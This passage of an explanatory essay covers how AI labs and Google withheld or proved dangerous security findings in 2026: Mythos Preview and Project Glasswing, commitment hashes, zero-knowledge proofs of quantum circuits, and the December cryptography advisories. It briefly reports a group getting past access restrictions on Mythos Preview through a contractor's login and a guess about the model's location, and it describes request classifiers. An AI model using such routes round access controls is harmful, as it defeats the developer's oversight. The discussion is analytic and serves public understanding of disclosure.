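OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, learned little from the announcement. On the day of the launch, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and would also restrict it to a small group of companies. OpenAI already had a programme for this purpose, Trusted Access for Cyber, so it did not need to copy Project Glasswing. The two laboratories had reached nearly the same capability and the same policy at about the same time, and Anthropic expected many companies to follow soon.

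On April 21 Bloomberg reported that members of a private online group had been using Mythos Preview without authorization since about the time of its release. The group collected information about unreleased AI models, and one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), the group used that person's access and guessed where the model was from details of Anthropic's practices that had leaked from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It had apparently not attacked anyone, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic had found no sign of intrusion beyond the contractor's systems.

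Stability AI had a worse leak in 2022. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights of its image model, Stable Diffusion, leaked 12 days after the company began offering it as a hosted service. The Mythos group seems to have gained only access to a model, which Anthropic could cut off. But the group needed only a contractor's login and a good guess to get past a restriction meant to keep out capable attackers.

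It is much harder to tell whether the announcement made other attackers increase their efforts to find vulnerabilities. Some already knew that AI could help them. According to Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report described state-backed hackers using it for partly automated attacks. For those groups, the new information was how good the tools had become.

Anthropic had been discussing the model's abilities with US officials before the launch, and in May it said it would work with the United States and allied governments to add more partners. Project Glasswing later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat the model as an urgent national security risk. It also pointed out that Opus 4.6,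 which Anthropic had released to everyone, had already marked a notable jump in February.

### The repair queue

After GPT-2, Congress heard testimony from OpenAI about fake text but had no obvious fix to order. With Mythos, defenders could fix each vulnerability as they learned of it. By May 22, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own systems. In an update to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave the example of Mozilla, which fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

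Open-source projects had a harder time, because many of them depend on a few volunteers. As of the same date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects, which had repaired 97, according to a notice on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). By November 2, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reports to 680 projects and 629 repairs. In those five months, it sent maintainers between six and seven new reports for every repair they completed. At that rate of repair, they would need nearly four years to clear the reports already waiting.

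That estimate is rough because Anthropic misses some repairs that maintainers make without announcing them, and some of the reports will turn out to be mistaken. But maintainers were clearly struggling. Serious vulnerabilities took two weeks on average to repair, and several maintainers told Anthropic they were overloaded. Some asked it to send reports more slowly.

By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, so more reports were on the way. In the terms of the disclosure models, Anthropic had made its own discovery of vulnerabilities very fast without making repair much faster for volunteers. Delaying the AI model's release helps only if the volunteers can catch up before someone else builds a similar one.

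They were also sorting through many reports that were less serious than the model had rated them. In April the hired reviewers had nearly always agreed with its ratings. In a larger sample in May, reviewers confirmed only 62 per cent of the vulnerabilities it had rated serious. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) then compared the model's ratings with the maintainers' own. Of the vulnerabilities that both had rated, the model rated 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and has a commercial interest in commenting, but each check by people further from Anthropic produced a lower figure.

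Garrity also found that, about five months into the project, Anthropic's summary page gave 421 repairs while its detailed list showed 202. Careless bookkeeping may explain some of the discrepancy, but it still weakened the evidence that was supposed to let outsiders check the claims.

Other people were finding the same vulnerabilities in the meantime. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic told them, and VulnCheck described another, in the encryption library OpenSSL, that AISLE had discovered and fixed well before Anthropic's report. Attackers can find unreported vulnerabilities just as easily as defenders can. While a confirmed vulnerability waits in Anthropic's queue, its maintainer may not know to repair it, and an attacker might use it.

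### Nine weeks later

In its May 22 update, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of a model like Mythos. On June 9, 18 days later, it released two versions of a newer and slightly stronger model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for approved defenders.

Fable 5 includes *classifiers*, programs that examine requests and flag the dangerous ones. Flagged requests about hacking, biology or chemistry go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, as do attempts at *distillation*, which means training a competing model on Fable 5's answers (The Hacker News, 2026). The safeguard against distillation protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. An Anthropic executive told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model because it had become more confident in its safeguards.

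Anthropic had kept its word in a narrow sense, since Mythos Preview itself never became generally available. But it went from "not strong enough" to a public release in less than three weeks, and outsiders could see the decision more easily than the reasons for it. Progress on repairs can't have been one of those reasons, because in late May open-source maintainers had fixed about 6 per cent of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to them.

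The safeguards also blocked legitimate security workers outside the programme. Anthropic let them apply for fewer restrictions, and in October it reorganised this access into three levels, with the Glasswing partners included in the most permissive.

### What the two delays bought

OpenAI used its nine months for research because there was no flaw to patch. Its partners learned that readers trusted machine-written news and that detectors were not good enough. Both findings were useful, though researchers could have reached them sooner if more of them had been given the model. Anthropic had nine weeks, which it used to build the classifiers. Its largest partners also used the time well because they had engineers who could repair their own code.

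The developers' leads were short in both cases. Two students reproduced GPT-2 within six months, working from OpenAI's paper. Mythos Preview would have cost far more to copy, but another laboratory had a similar model almost ready when it was announced. The cost of training prevented students and most criminals, who were a large part of the danger, from building such a model, but it did little to slow the nearest competitor.

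Readers also doubted different things about the two announcements. Anyone could try the small GPT-2 and believe that a larger one wrote better, so they argued about whether convincing text was dangerous. With Mythos, readers accepted that a model that could break into computers would be dangerous, but they argued about how much better it was than models already on sale. Anthropic could not let the public try it to find out. Repaired vulnerabilities and outside tests provided some evidence, but only weeks or months after people had formed opinions from the headlines.

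OpenAI could not take back GPT-2's weights after November 2019, but Anthropic can still withdraw Fable 5 if the classifiers fail.

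## Ways to prove a withheld result: commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and blind tests

Readers who doubted the claims about Mythos Preview had to wait for the flaws to be fixed or trust the few people who had tested it, much as the public had to trust the Skipjack reviewers in 1993. Cryptographers know several ways a developer can keep a method secret and still offer evidence that anyone can check.

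### Sealing a statement with a hash

A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash. With a good function, nobody knows how to recover a text from its hash or find two texts with the same hash. In a *cryptographic commitment*, a developer publishes the hash of a statement now and the statement itself later. Anyone can then hash the statement and check whether the result matches the published hash.

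Suppose Alice wants to predict the winner of a race between ten horses, numbered 0 to 9, without revealing her choice before the race. She picks horse 7 and appends a random four-digit number, 4821, called a *salt*. She squares 74821, which gives 5,598,182,041, and publishes the middle four digits, 8182. After the race she reveals the 7 and the 4821, and everyone can repeat the calculation.

If Alice had left out the salt, a friend could have put all ten horse numbers through the same steps to see which one matched. With the salt, he has 100,000 combinations to try. About ten of them will give 8182, probably for several different horses, so he can't tell which she chose. But Alice could also exploit this by searching after the race for a salt that makes the winning horse give 8182. Real hash functions prevent that because their outputs are far longer. SHA-3, a US standard, can produce 512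 bits.

An opened commitment proves that the text existed when the hash was published, but not that the text is true or important. Alice could also have published ten commitments, one for each horse, and opened only the winner's, so readers need to know how many commitments were never opened.

On November 29, 2026, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson said that he had received a briefing on an unpublished Anthropic paper, and he posted a hash of its title. Somebody had recovered the title by 7:10 the next morning, according to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This was possible because the hash had no salt.

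Anyone could search for the title by hashing guesses, without inverting the hash function. The title of a cryptography paper is short and uses a small technical vocabulary, and people were already speculating about the subject. A machine that tests a billion guesses a second would test a trillion candidate titles in about 17 minutes. A random 128-bit salt would have made the search infeasible. The harm was small because Anthropic released the paper that evening, but a title is location information, and Hoskinson presumably meant to keep it secret.

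### Anthropic's sealed flaws

Anthropic published commitments of this kind with Mythos Preview in April 2026, for software flaws that had not yet been fixed. One was for a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. Carlini and colleagues made the commitments by hashing a document about each flaw with SHA-3, and promised to replace each hash with its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

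By November 2, Anthropic had 7,349 hashes in a public ledger. The opened entries with public security advisories covered 98 separate flaws, or just over 1 per cent of the total. The number opened may be somewhat higher, since maintainers can fix a flaw without issuing an advisory.

Opening entries slowly does not by itself break Anthropic's promise, because the deadline is counted from when Anthropic reports a flaw, so a flaw still waiting for review has none. In June, VulnCheck found ten entries that had passed 90 days and were still sealed, but the April promise allowed another 45 days.

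To check an opened entry, a reader downloads a file and compares its hash with the one in the ledger. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the file includes the severity ratings from when Anthropic computed the hash. Severity was later disputed, and including the ratings means Anthropic can't quietly lower one after a maintainer disagrees. The ledger also keeps withdrawn entries visible, which guards against Alice's trick with the ten horses. VulnCheck counted 245 withdrawals when the ledger had 2,736 entries.

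The dates are weaker evidence. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. A commitment is mainly supposed to establish a date, so a careful reader would rely on the day an outsider first saved a copy of the hash.

### Proving a statement without explaining it

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Ruth says she knows a number whose square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Her secret is 10, because 10 squared is 100, which leaves 23. Anyone could find this by trial and error, but if 77 were replaced by the product of two very large primes, finding such a number would be as hard as factoring the product.

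Sam wants evidence that Ruth knows the secret. Ruth picks a random number, say 6, squares it and sends him 36. Sam then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks for the random number and checks that 6 squared is 36. If it lands tails, he asks for the random number multiplied by the secret, which is 60. He checks that 60 squared (3,600) and 36 times 23 (828) leave the same remainder, 58, when divided by 77. They repeat this with a new random number each time.

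Such a proof needs three properties:

- *Completeness* means that an honest prover passes. Ruth can always answer both questions.
- *Soundness* means that a false claim almost always fails. Without the secret, Ruth could prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, since dividing one answer by the other would give her the secret. Her chance of surviving 20 rounds would be about one in a million.
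- *Zero knowledge* means that the checker learns nothing more. Sam sees either a random number or a random number multiplied by the secret, which looks just as random. He could write a convincing fake record of the whole exchange by choosing the coin tosses first, so a real record can't teach him anything about the secret.

This is close to the chip-card scheme that Feige, Fiat and Shamir tried to patent in 1986. Later systems can prove that almost any computer program ran correctly on a hidden input. For example, a prover can show that a program added two hidden numbers and got 5 without revealing whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

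### Google's hidden circuits

A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography using Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. Nobody has built one, but researchers regularly publish estimates of how large it would have to be so that defenders can judge how quickly to move to post-quantum cryptography. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, warned that researchers might at some point stop publishing these estimates to avoid helping adversaries.

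In March 2026 Google's quantum computing group published new estimates for breaking the 256-bit curve that protects Bitcoin and Ethereum, in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026). It withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations that a quantum computer would carry out, and compared this with coordinated disclosure of flaws that are hard to repair. The group also thought that estimates without evidence could do harm, because a cryptocurrency depends on public confidence. Google Research wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that unsupported estimates "can themselves represent an attack on the system", so the group published a zero-knowledge proof.

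Aaronson heard about the results early, and they reminded him of the physicists Frisch and Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a chain reaction would need and did not publish the answer. Babbush and colleagues cite him on both sides of the argument because he had recently moved between supporting total non-disclosure and supporting full transparency.

The estimates use two measures. *Logical qubits* are the reliable units of quantum memory, each built from many unreliable physical ones. *Toffoli gates* are the operations that take up most of the running time. Google's two versions of the attack needed these resources:

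| | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Estimated running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer qubits | 1,200 | 90 million | 23 minutes |
| Fewer gates | 1,450 | 70 million | 18 minutes |

The best earlier estimate with a comparable number of gates was about 200 million, with more than twice as many logical qubits. Half of the new attack does not depend on the victim's key, so an attacker could do that half in advance and finish the rest in 9 to 12 minutes. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it is recorded.

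The proof showed only that Google had a circuit for one step of the attack, adding two points on the curve, within stated limits. The version with fewer qubits used at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and it gave the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. Readers could work out the rest of the gate count from published methods. The full attack needs 28 such additions, each with about 197,000 extra gates for looking up values in a table, for a total of about 81 million gates, within the 90 million that Google announced. The proof did not cover the running times or the estimate of half a million physical qubits, which depended on assumptions about future hardware.

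Shor's algorithm still works if the circuit is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, so Google needed enough tests to catch a circuit that was wrong more often. Such a circuit would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of at most 1 in 2¹³⁰. Google could not choose easy tests, because its program derived them from the circuit, using another idea of Fiat and Shamir's. A cheat could keep altering a bad circuit until it got tests it could pass, but this would take far too many attempts.

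### A proof with no gates

Readers still had to trust the hash function, the proof system and Google's program for checking the circuit. Babbush and colleagues noted the irony that a big enough quantum computer could forge their proof, because the proof system relies on elliptic curves.

Keegan Ryan, of the security company Trail of Bits, forged such a proof with an ordinary computer. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes two mistakes in Google's checking program. The program did not confirm that each operation in the secret circuit had a valid code number, and Ryan found invalid numbers that made it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. It also let an operation overwrite its own input, which erases information in a way that a quantum circuit can't. Ryan's proof passed Google's checker with a reported count of 1,164 qubits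 and no Toffoli gates, although the circuit actually used about 6 million Toffoli gates.

Google repaired the program, and the mistakes did not affect Google's circuits. But before the repair, nobody outside Google could have distinguished its proof from a forgery, so the proof was little better evidence than the company's word. Ryan could find the mistakes only because Google had published the checking program. He concluded that zero-knowledge proofs require people to trust programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead of scientific experts. That is still an improvement if many people examine the program, since nobody outside Google could examine the circuit.

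### The secret lasts two months

Schrottenloher, who works at INRIA, published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* on June 1, 2026. Its circuits use about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's but 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. He released all of his code.

The person who had found Google's circuits congratulated him the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that multiplication is the step that uses the most resources when adding two points. Four months before the proof, his group had published a more compact way to multiply, in a paper about a different algorithm. Anyone who read both papers could combine them, and he had not expected the circuits to stay secret through the year.

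Gidney gives three reasons to expect such proofs to fail again. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and because quantum computing is such a small field, the number of people working on the problem could grow a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists can be enough to help others find it. A violent adversary can also learn from the proof exactly whom to threaten. He concludes that "we should just publish openly."

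His first reason has some support. He wrote that somebody was creating a public contest as a direct consequence of Google's paper. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest of this kind, in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents improved a circuit for the same step. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both that paper and Google's. By July 26 the best circuit had 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates. The contest set a slightly easier task than Google's, but a version of the circuit adapted to the full attack still needed fewer qubits and gates than Google's circuits. By November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be* (2026) could cite an estimate of 25 to 28 million gates for the whole attack.

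It's harder to say how much of this progress the announcement caused. A Chinese group posted a related method within days of Google's paper, so the group must have started before the paper appeared, and Schrottenloher had already worked on the problem. Full publication would also have drawn attention and given everyone the circuits immediately.

Gidney's testimony is more credible because he is criticising his own group's decision. But this was an unusually hard case for secrecy, since Google had already published the main idea. No thief could have used the circuits in 2026, because the attack would need 500,000 physical qubits and Google's best processor has 105, according to Physics World. Withholding the circuits would therefore have helped only if they had stayed secret for years.

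The proof gave defenders a credible estimate two months before anyone could check it openly, and Schrottenloher's work confirmed that Google had been honest. But Ivezic, a security consultant, argues in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) that security teams could use the numbers with confidence only once the circuits were public.

### Setting the developer a problem

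A developer that can break a system in practice can prove it more simply by solving a fresh problem set by an outsider, who sees only the answer. To test a claim about factoring, the outsider multiplies two secret primes and sends the developer the product. If the product is 8,633, the developer should return 89 and 97, which she can check by multiplying. In a real test, the primes would have hundreds of digits, so no known method could factor the product.

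For a signature scheme, the tester creates a new pair of keys, sends the public one and asks for a signature on a message she chooses. This test would have suited Anthropic's attack on HAWK. Anthropic published the attack in full, but its code checks a recovered key in much the same way. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the code signs a message with the recovered key and gives the signature to the official US reference program. The attack doesn't recover the owner's original secret, but its signatures still pass.

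The problem has to be new, so the developer can't have worked on it for years or obtained the answer from whoever set it. Several problems are better than one, and a time limit shows how fast the attack is. Shamir's 1989 demonstration against eight-round DES persuaded an audience in a similar way, without revealing the method.

This doesn't work for an attack that takes too much computation to run. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in Cryptography Engineering (2026) that Claude's attack on shortened AES takes 2⁸⁹ operations. At a billion a second, that is about 20 billion years. He called the result an on-paper analysis that might not give a real speedup once someone had worked out all the details. The developer could demonstrate the attack on a smaller version of the cipher, but outsiders would have to trust that it scales up as claimed. One of the lattice papers that Anthropic released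 in November has a similar problem, because its method is faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

If the developer had a computer-checked proof that the attack takes a certain number of steps, it could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the checker had accepted that proof, without revealing it. But the developer would have to state precisely which cipher the attack breaks and how fast, and outsiders would have to examine that statement for loopholes.

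Broad claims about a model are even harder to prove. If a laboratory says that its model can find weaknesses in cryptography, a correct answer to a challenge shows that somebody there can break one system, but not whether the model found the attack by itself, how many attempts failed or what else the model could break. An examiner could plant flaws in new programs and count how many the model found, but the score would apply only to flaws like the planted ones.

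### What a convincing proof gives away

Better evidence also helps rivals. In the earlier model of a rival's search, a rival that thought an attack had a 20 per cent chance of existing expected to gain 8 from a search costing 10, so it did not search. If a zero-knowledge proof made the rival certain that the attack existed, its expected gain would rise to 40, so it would search. Defenders need the same certainty before they pay for repairs, so the developer can't publicly persuade defenders without also persuading rivals.

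The evidence can also show others where to look. A challenge test reveals which system is under attack, and the time taken suggests how efficient the method is. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that their proof revealed two features of their design, though both were common in earlier work. Their figures revealed a little more. Trail of Bits noticed that one well-known way of doing the most resource-intensive step needs 512 extra qubits, too many to fit within Google's total, so anyone trying to copy the circuits knew that Google must have avoided or solved that problem.

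A salted, sealed commitment reveals much less, but readers have almost no reason to believe the claim until the developer opens the commitment. The developer could instead run a challenge test in front of a standards body or a few foreign governments. Fewer rivals would then learn of the result, but everyone else would have to trust the witnesses.

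## The encryption weaknesses announced in late 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography without naming the affected systems or offering a proof. In March, Google had named the systems its quantum circuits could attack and offered a proof. Many readers confused the December announcement with papers Anthropic had published five days earlier on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. The withheld findings do not affect those standards, so they presumably concern the older systems that the standards are meant to replace.

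### Two weeks of rumours

On November 16 Anthropic sent drafts of its lattice papers to several outside cryptographers. Rumours of a secret breakthrough started at about the same time. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the rumours included false claims that somebody had broken RSA.

On November 25 Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that the laboratories were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", and predicted that some of their algorithms would break systems in use. Mowshowitz, who compiled a timeline of the next ten days, thinks much of the early talk came from people who misread Aaronson. Charles Hoskinson's unsalted hash then revealed the title of an Anthropic paper. According to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), Drake, who is at the Ethereum Foundation, has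 said that Anthropic postponed the papers twice as speculation grew. The report is a weak source because it was written by an AI.

A few hours before the papers appeared, Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, ranked the likely targets. He thought secret-key ciphers were safest because they have little mathematical structure to exploit. Among public-key systems, he expected the lattice schemes to be easiest to attack, since cryptographers had studied them least, and RSA to be among the hardest, with elliptic curves in between. He also quoted Moxie Marlinspike, creator of the messaging app Signal, on why factoring might resist attack. Language models seem to do well by connecting specialities that no single person knows, but factoring is so famous that someone would probably have noticed a useful connection already.

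### The lattice papers

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on results found by unreleased Claude models, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One paper describes a new quantum attack on the mathematical problems behind two US standards: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which makes digital signatures. The other three strengthen the case for a simpler kind of lattice that neither standard uses.

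The attack exploits a shortcut that makes the standards efficient. A lattice scheme needs a large table of numbers. In an *unstructured* lattice, the numbers are independent, so the keys are long. In a *structured* lattice, the designers divide the table into square blocks, store only one row of each and shift that row to get the others. This makes the keys much shorter but creates a pattern that an attacker may be able to use.

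The difficulty of the best earlier attacks grows exponentially with the block size, *n*. The difficulty of Anthropic's attack grows far more slowly, roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, but this helps only once *n* is large enough. Suppose, with invented constants, that the old attack takes 2 to the power *n* steps and the new one takes 2 to the power 20 × (log₂ *n*)². The new attack is then much faster when *n* is 4,096, taking 2²⁸⁸⁰ steps instead of 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, but much slower when *n* is 256, taking 2¹²⁸⁰ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶.

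ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use blocks of 256. Their stronger versions have more blocks, not larger ones, so they don't move into the range where the new attack has an advantage. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers formed in November to review attacks discovered by AI, called the scale of the attack "galactic", a term for algorithms that are faster in theory but only on impossibly large problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic tried to make the attack practical and failed.

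CIRG's members expect other researchers to improve the attack soon, but don't know whether the improvements will ever make the standards easier to break. Anthropic wrote that the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. But it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems of either kind. CIRG considered this meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure.

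The group advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It recommended the highest security level that each application can support, and *hybrids*, which combine two schemes built on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. It also urged standards bodies to approve more alternatives, even if they are less efficient.

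CIRG's members had the drafts for two weeks, less than half the time the Skipjack reviewers had in 1993. But anyone who doubted their verdict could read the papers the same evening.

### What officials and companies wrote

By 12:35 p.m. on December 2, the US government had issued two notices. In the first, NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems, which carry classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, explaining that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. The agency issued the second, for a wider public, with the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

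At 10:23 that night, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the advice in a two-sentence statement. *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) reprints it. NIST (2026) published its own statement the next afternoon, and Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs on December 5, but nobody named a broken algorithm.

| Issued by | Date | How serious is it? | Advice |
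|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | December 2 | "a significant threat", taken together with quantum computing | Accelerate the transition immediately |
| NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | December 2 | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | Government and industry should upgrade together "expeditiously" |
| Eight companies | December 2 | No assessment | Adopt NIST's post-quantum standards "as soon as possible" |
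| NIST | December 3 | Confident in its post-quantum standards | "aggressively accelerate" existing plans, starting with high-risk systems |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | December 5 | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | Follow the NSA's steps |

Both government notices could be true, although they seem to contradict each other. The NSA was writing for people whose secrets have to last for decades, and its "significant threat" included quantum computers. The joint notice ruled out only a threat that was both immediate and widespread. Valsorda suggested that the attack might be barely practical, so few organisations could afford to run it for now. British officials were a little more reassuring. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes a report in The Register that they had confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat".

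NIST's reassurance covered only the new standards, which nobody had said were broken. It had assessed the research "reported by Anthropic", which, as Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, appears to mean the published lattice papers. On the older standards, NIST said only that it was reviewing them and would soon publish an earlier date for retiring them.

### Reading the NSA's list

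Along with its notice, the NSA published an advisory that tells operators to record which algorithms they use and check for any the agency had not approved. Its examples were elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, the signature method EdDSA, the older signature method DSA, pairing-based cryptography, and outdated versions of Diffie and Hellman's key exchange. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries, used this list to work out what the companies had found.

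He first concluded that the attack probably runs on ordinary computers. A better quantum algorithm would not be much of a threat without progress in building quantum computers, and the officials had not mentioned any.

Next Valsorda looked for what the listed systems had in common. The most widely used curve missing from the NSA's approved list was P-256, a 256-bit curve. The other common 256-bit curve, Curve25519, is the basis for the main form of EdDSA. Pairing-based cryptography uses more specialised curves, but most of them have about the same effective size. He discounted DSA and the outdated key exchanges because hardly anyone on the web still uses them, which left systems that rely on curves of about 256 bits.

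The systems that the NSA still accepted fitted this pattern. Operators who couldn't yet use post-quantum signatures for their most important keys could use P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA, or in some cases 2,048-bit RSA with older equipment. The NSA also dropped its long-standing objection to hybrids and accepted one that combines ML-KEM with Curve25519. Valsorda took this as a sign that the agency was in a hurry, since that hybrid is the most widely available option.

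An attack could plausibly make P-256 insecure and leave P-384 usable. P-256 nominally gives 128 bits of security and P-384 gives 192. If an attack cut both by three-eighths, an arbitrary fraction, P-256 would fall to 80 bits and P-384 to 120. A million machines each performing a billion steps a second would need about 38 years for an 80-bit attack and tens of trillions of years for a 120-bit one.

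But outsiders don't know how much weaker P-256 has become, if it has weakened at all. The same million machines would need about 40 million years to break it if it had 100 bits of security left, and five hours if it had 64. The practical danger also depends on what else the attacker needs. In *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, int08h (2026) asks whether she needs only the public key, many signatures from one device, or an enormous table that she has to calculate just once. An attack that needs many signatures, for example, would be useless against a key that has signed only a few messages.

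### How good the inference is

The NSA's list is weaker evidence of a new attack than it first appears, because most of it was old policy that an official who knew of no such attack could have written down. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, whom int08h cites, objected that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved algorithms a decade earlier. Ryan Hurst had made a similar point about the systems the agency still allowed. Matishak and Martin (2026) confirm in *Feds* that none of the listed systems had approval for national security use.

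An existing deadline may also explain the timing. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the NSA's rules for national security systems already had a deadline on January 1, so a reminder in December was not strange in itself. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, wrote that people were reading too much into the notices, which he saw as reflecting a strategic priority, not an emergency.

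The NSA's changes are more informative than what it repeated. Its acceptance of a hybrid shows urgency but not where the weakness is. Its allowance for 2,048-bit RSA is a better clue, because it made no such exception for P-256, which officially gives more security. One explanation is that P-256 is now the weaker of the two. Another is that operators have a lot of old equipment that supports only 2,048-bit RSA.

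Schneier drew the same conclusion as Valsorda, but he quoted Valsorda's post, so the two readings are not independent. Later on December 3 he added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of the word, and that he didn't know the details. int08h mentions an anonymous source who also named Curve25519. Also on December 3, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256. Google had signed the eight-company statement and may have known more than the public, or it may just have followed the NSA's list.

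On this evidence, a weakness in 256-bit curves is more likely than not. That would be enough for an intelligence service deciding where to direct its mathematicians. In the search model, the officials raised *q* by confirming that a weakness existed, and the advisory probably raised *s* by suggesting where it was. This was hard to avoid, because operators can't replace the vulnerable systems first unless someone tells them which ones are vulnerable.

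### Contradictory advice about RSA

On December 2, Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, posted a warning. He said his company had been "briefed on something", that it was "a big deal" and that he couldn't yet give all the details. When asked which systems were affected, he told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was. In *Prince*, Constantin (2026) contrasts this advice with Valsorda's view that RSA looked fine as a stopgap. Steve Bellovin, who had worked with Blaze at Bell Labs, agreed with Valsorda. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), he inferred from the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA that AI had made no progress on factoring.

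This disagreement mattered to companies that couldn't yet use post-quantum signatures. Such a company might replace its P-256 keys with 3,072-bit RSA keys, which would protect it for a while if Valsorda's reading was right. If Prince's was, the company would gain nothing from the change and would have to replace its keys again.

Prince had been briefed and Valsorda apparently had not, which might give Prince's word more weight, but he may only have meant that people should replace both, as the post-quantum standards require anyway. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), Prince later retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which accept RSA for now.

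The laboratories could settle the question by reporting how much effort they had put into failed attempts to factor large numbers with their models. On November 30, CIRG had urged them to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they devoted to each. This is easy to do for published research, but when a laboratory is withholding an attack, rivals could use a list of the systems that resisted to identify the remaining possible targets.

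### Whether the NSA already knew

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed". Soghoian asks whether the NSA found them first, and says only people with access to classified information can answer. The agency claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and the public knows very little about what they have achieved since the Second World War. He also thinks the government's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it discovers is biased towards secrecy.

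This is speculation, and the public record is consistent with more than one explanation. Bellovin recounts that the NSA urged people to switch from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005, then in 2015 advised those who hadn't switched not to spend much on it. The NSA's stated reason was that quantum computers would eventually break both systems. A suspicious reader could instead infer that the agency had learned something about the curves, but it continued to approve P-384 for its own classified systems, which would have been reckless if it knew of a weakness in elliptic curves of every size.

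The list of affected curves would be a useful clue to the cause. The NSA generated P-256 from a starting value it never explained, so a weakness in that curve alone would revive the suspicions that followed Dual_EC. But Daniel Bernstein, who had sued the government over the export rules, designed Curve25519 independently. If the attack works on both curves, a rigged starting value can't be the whole explanation.

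### Prices, browsers and deadlines

Bitcoin relies on a 256-bit curve, so traders had reason to worry. Its price was $59,296 on the afternoon of December 2, down 2 per cent, according to Basis Desk, and Constantin reported the next day that it was at a two-year low. The warning may have caused only part of this fall. Ethereum's currency, which relies on the same curve, was down 1.3 per cent.

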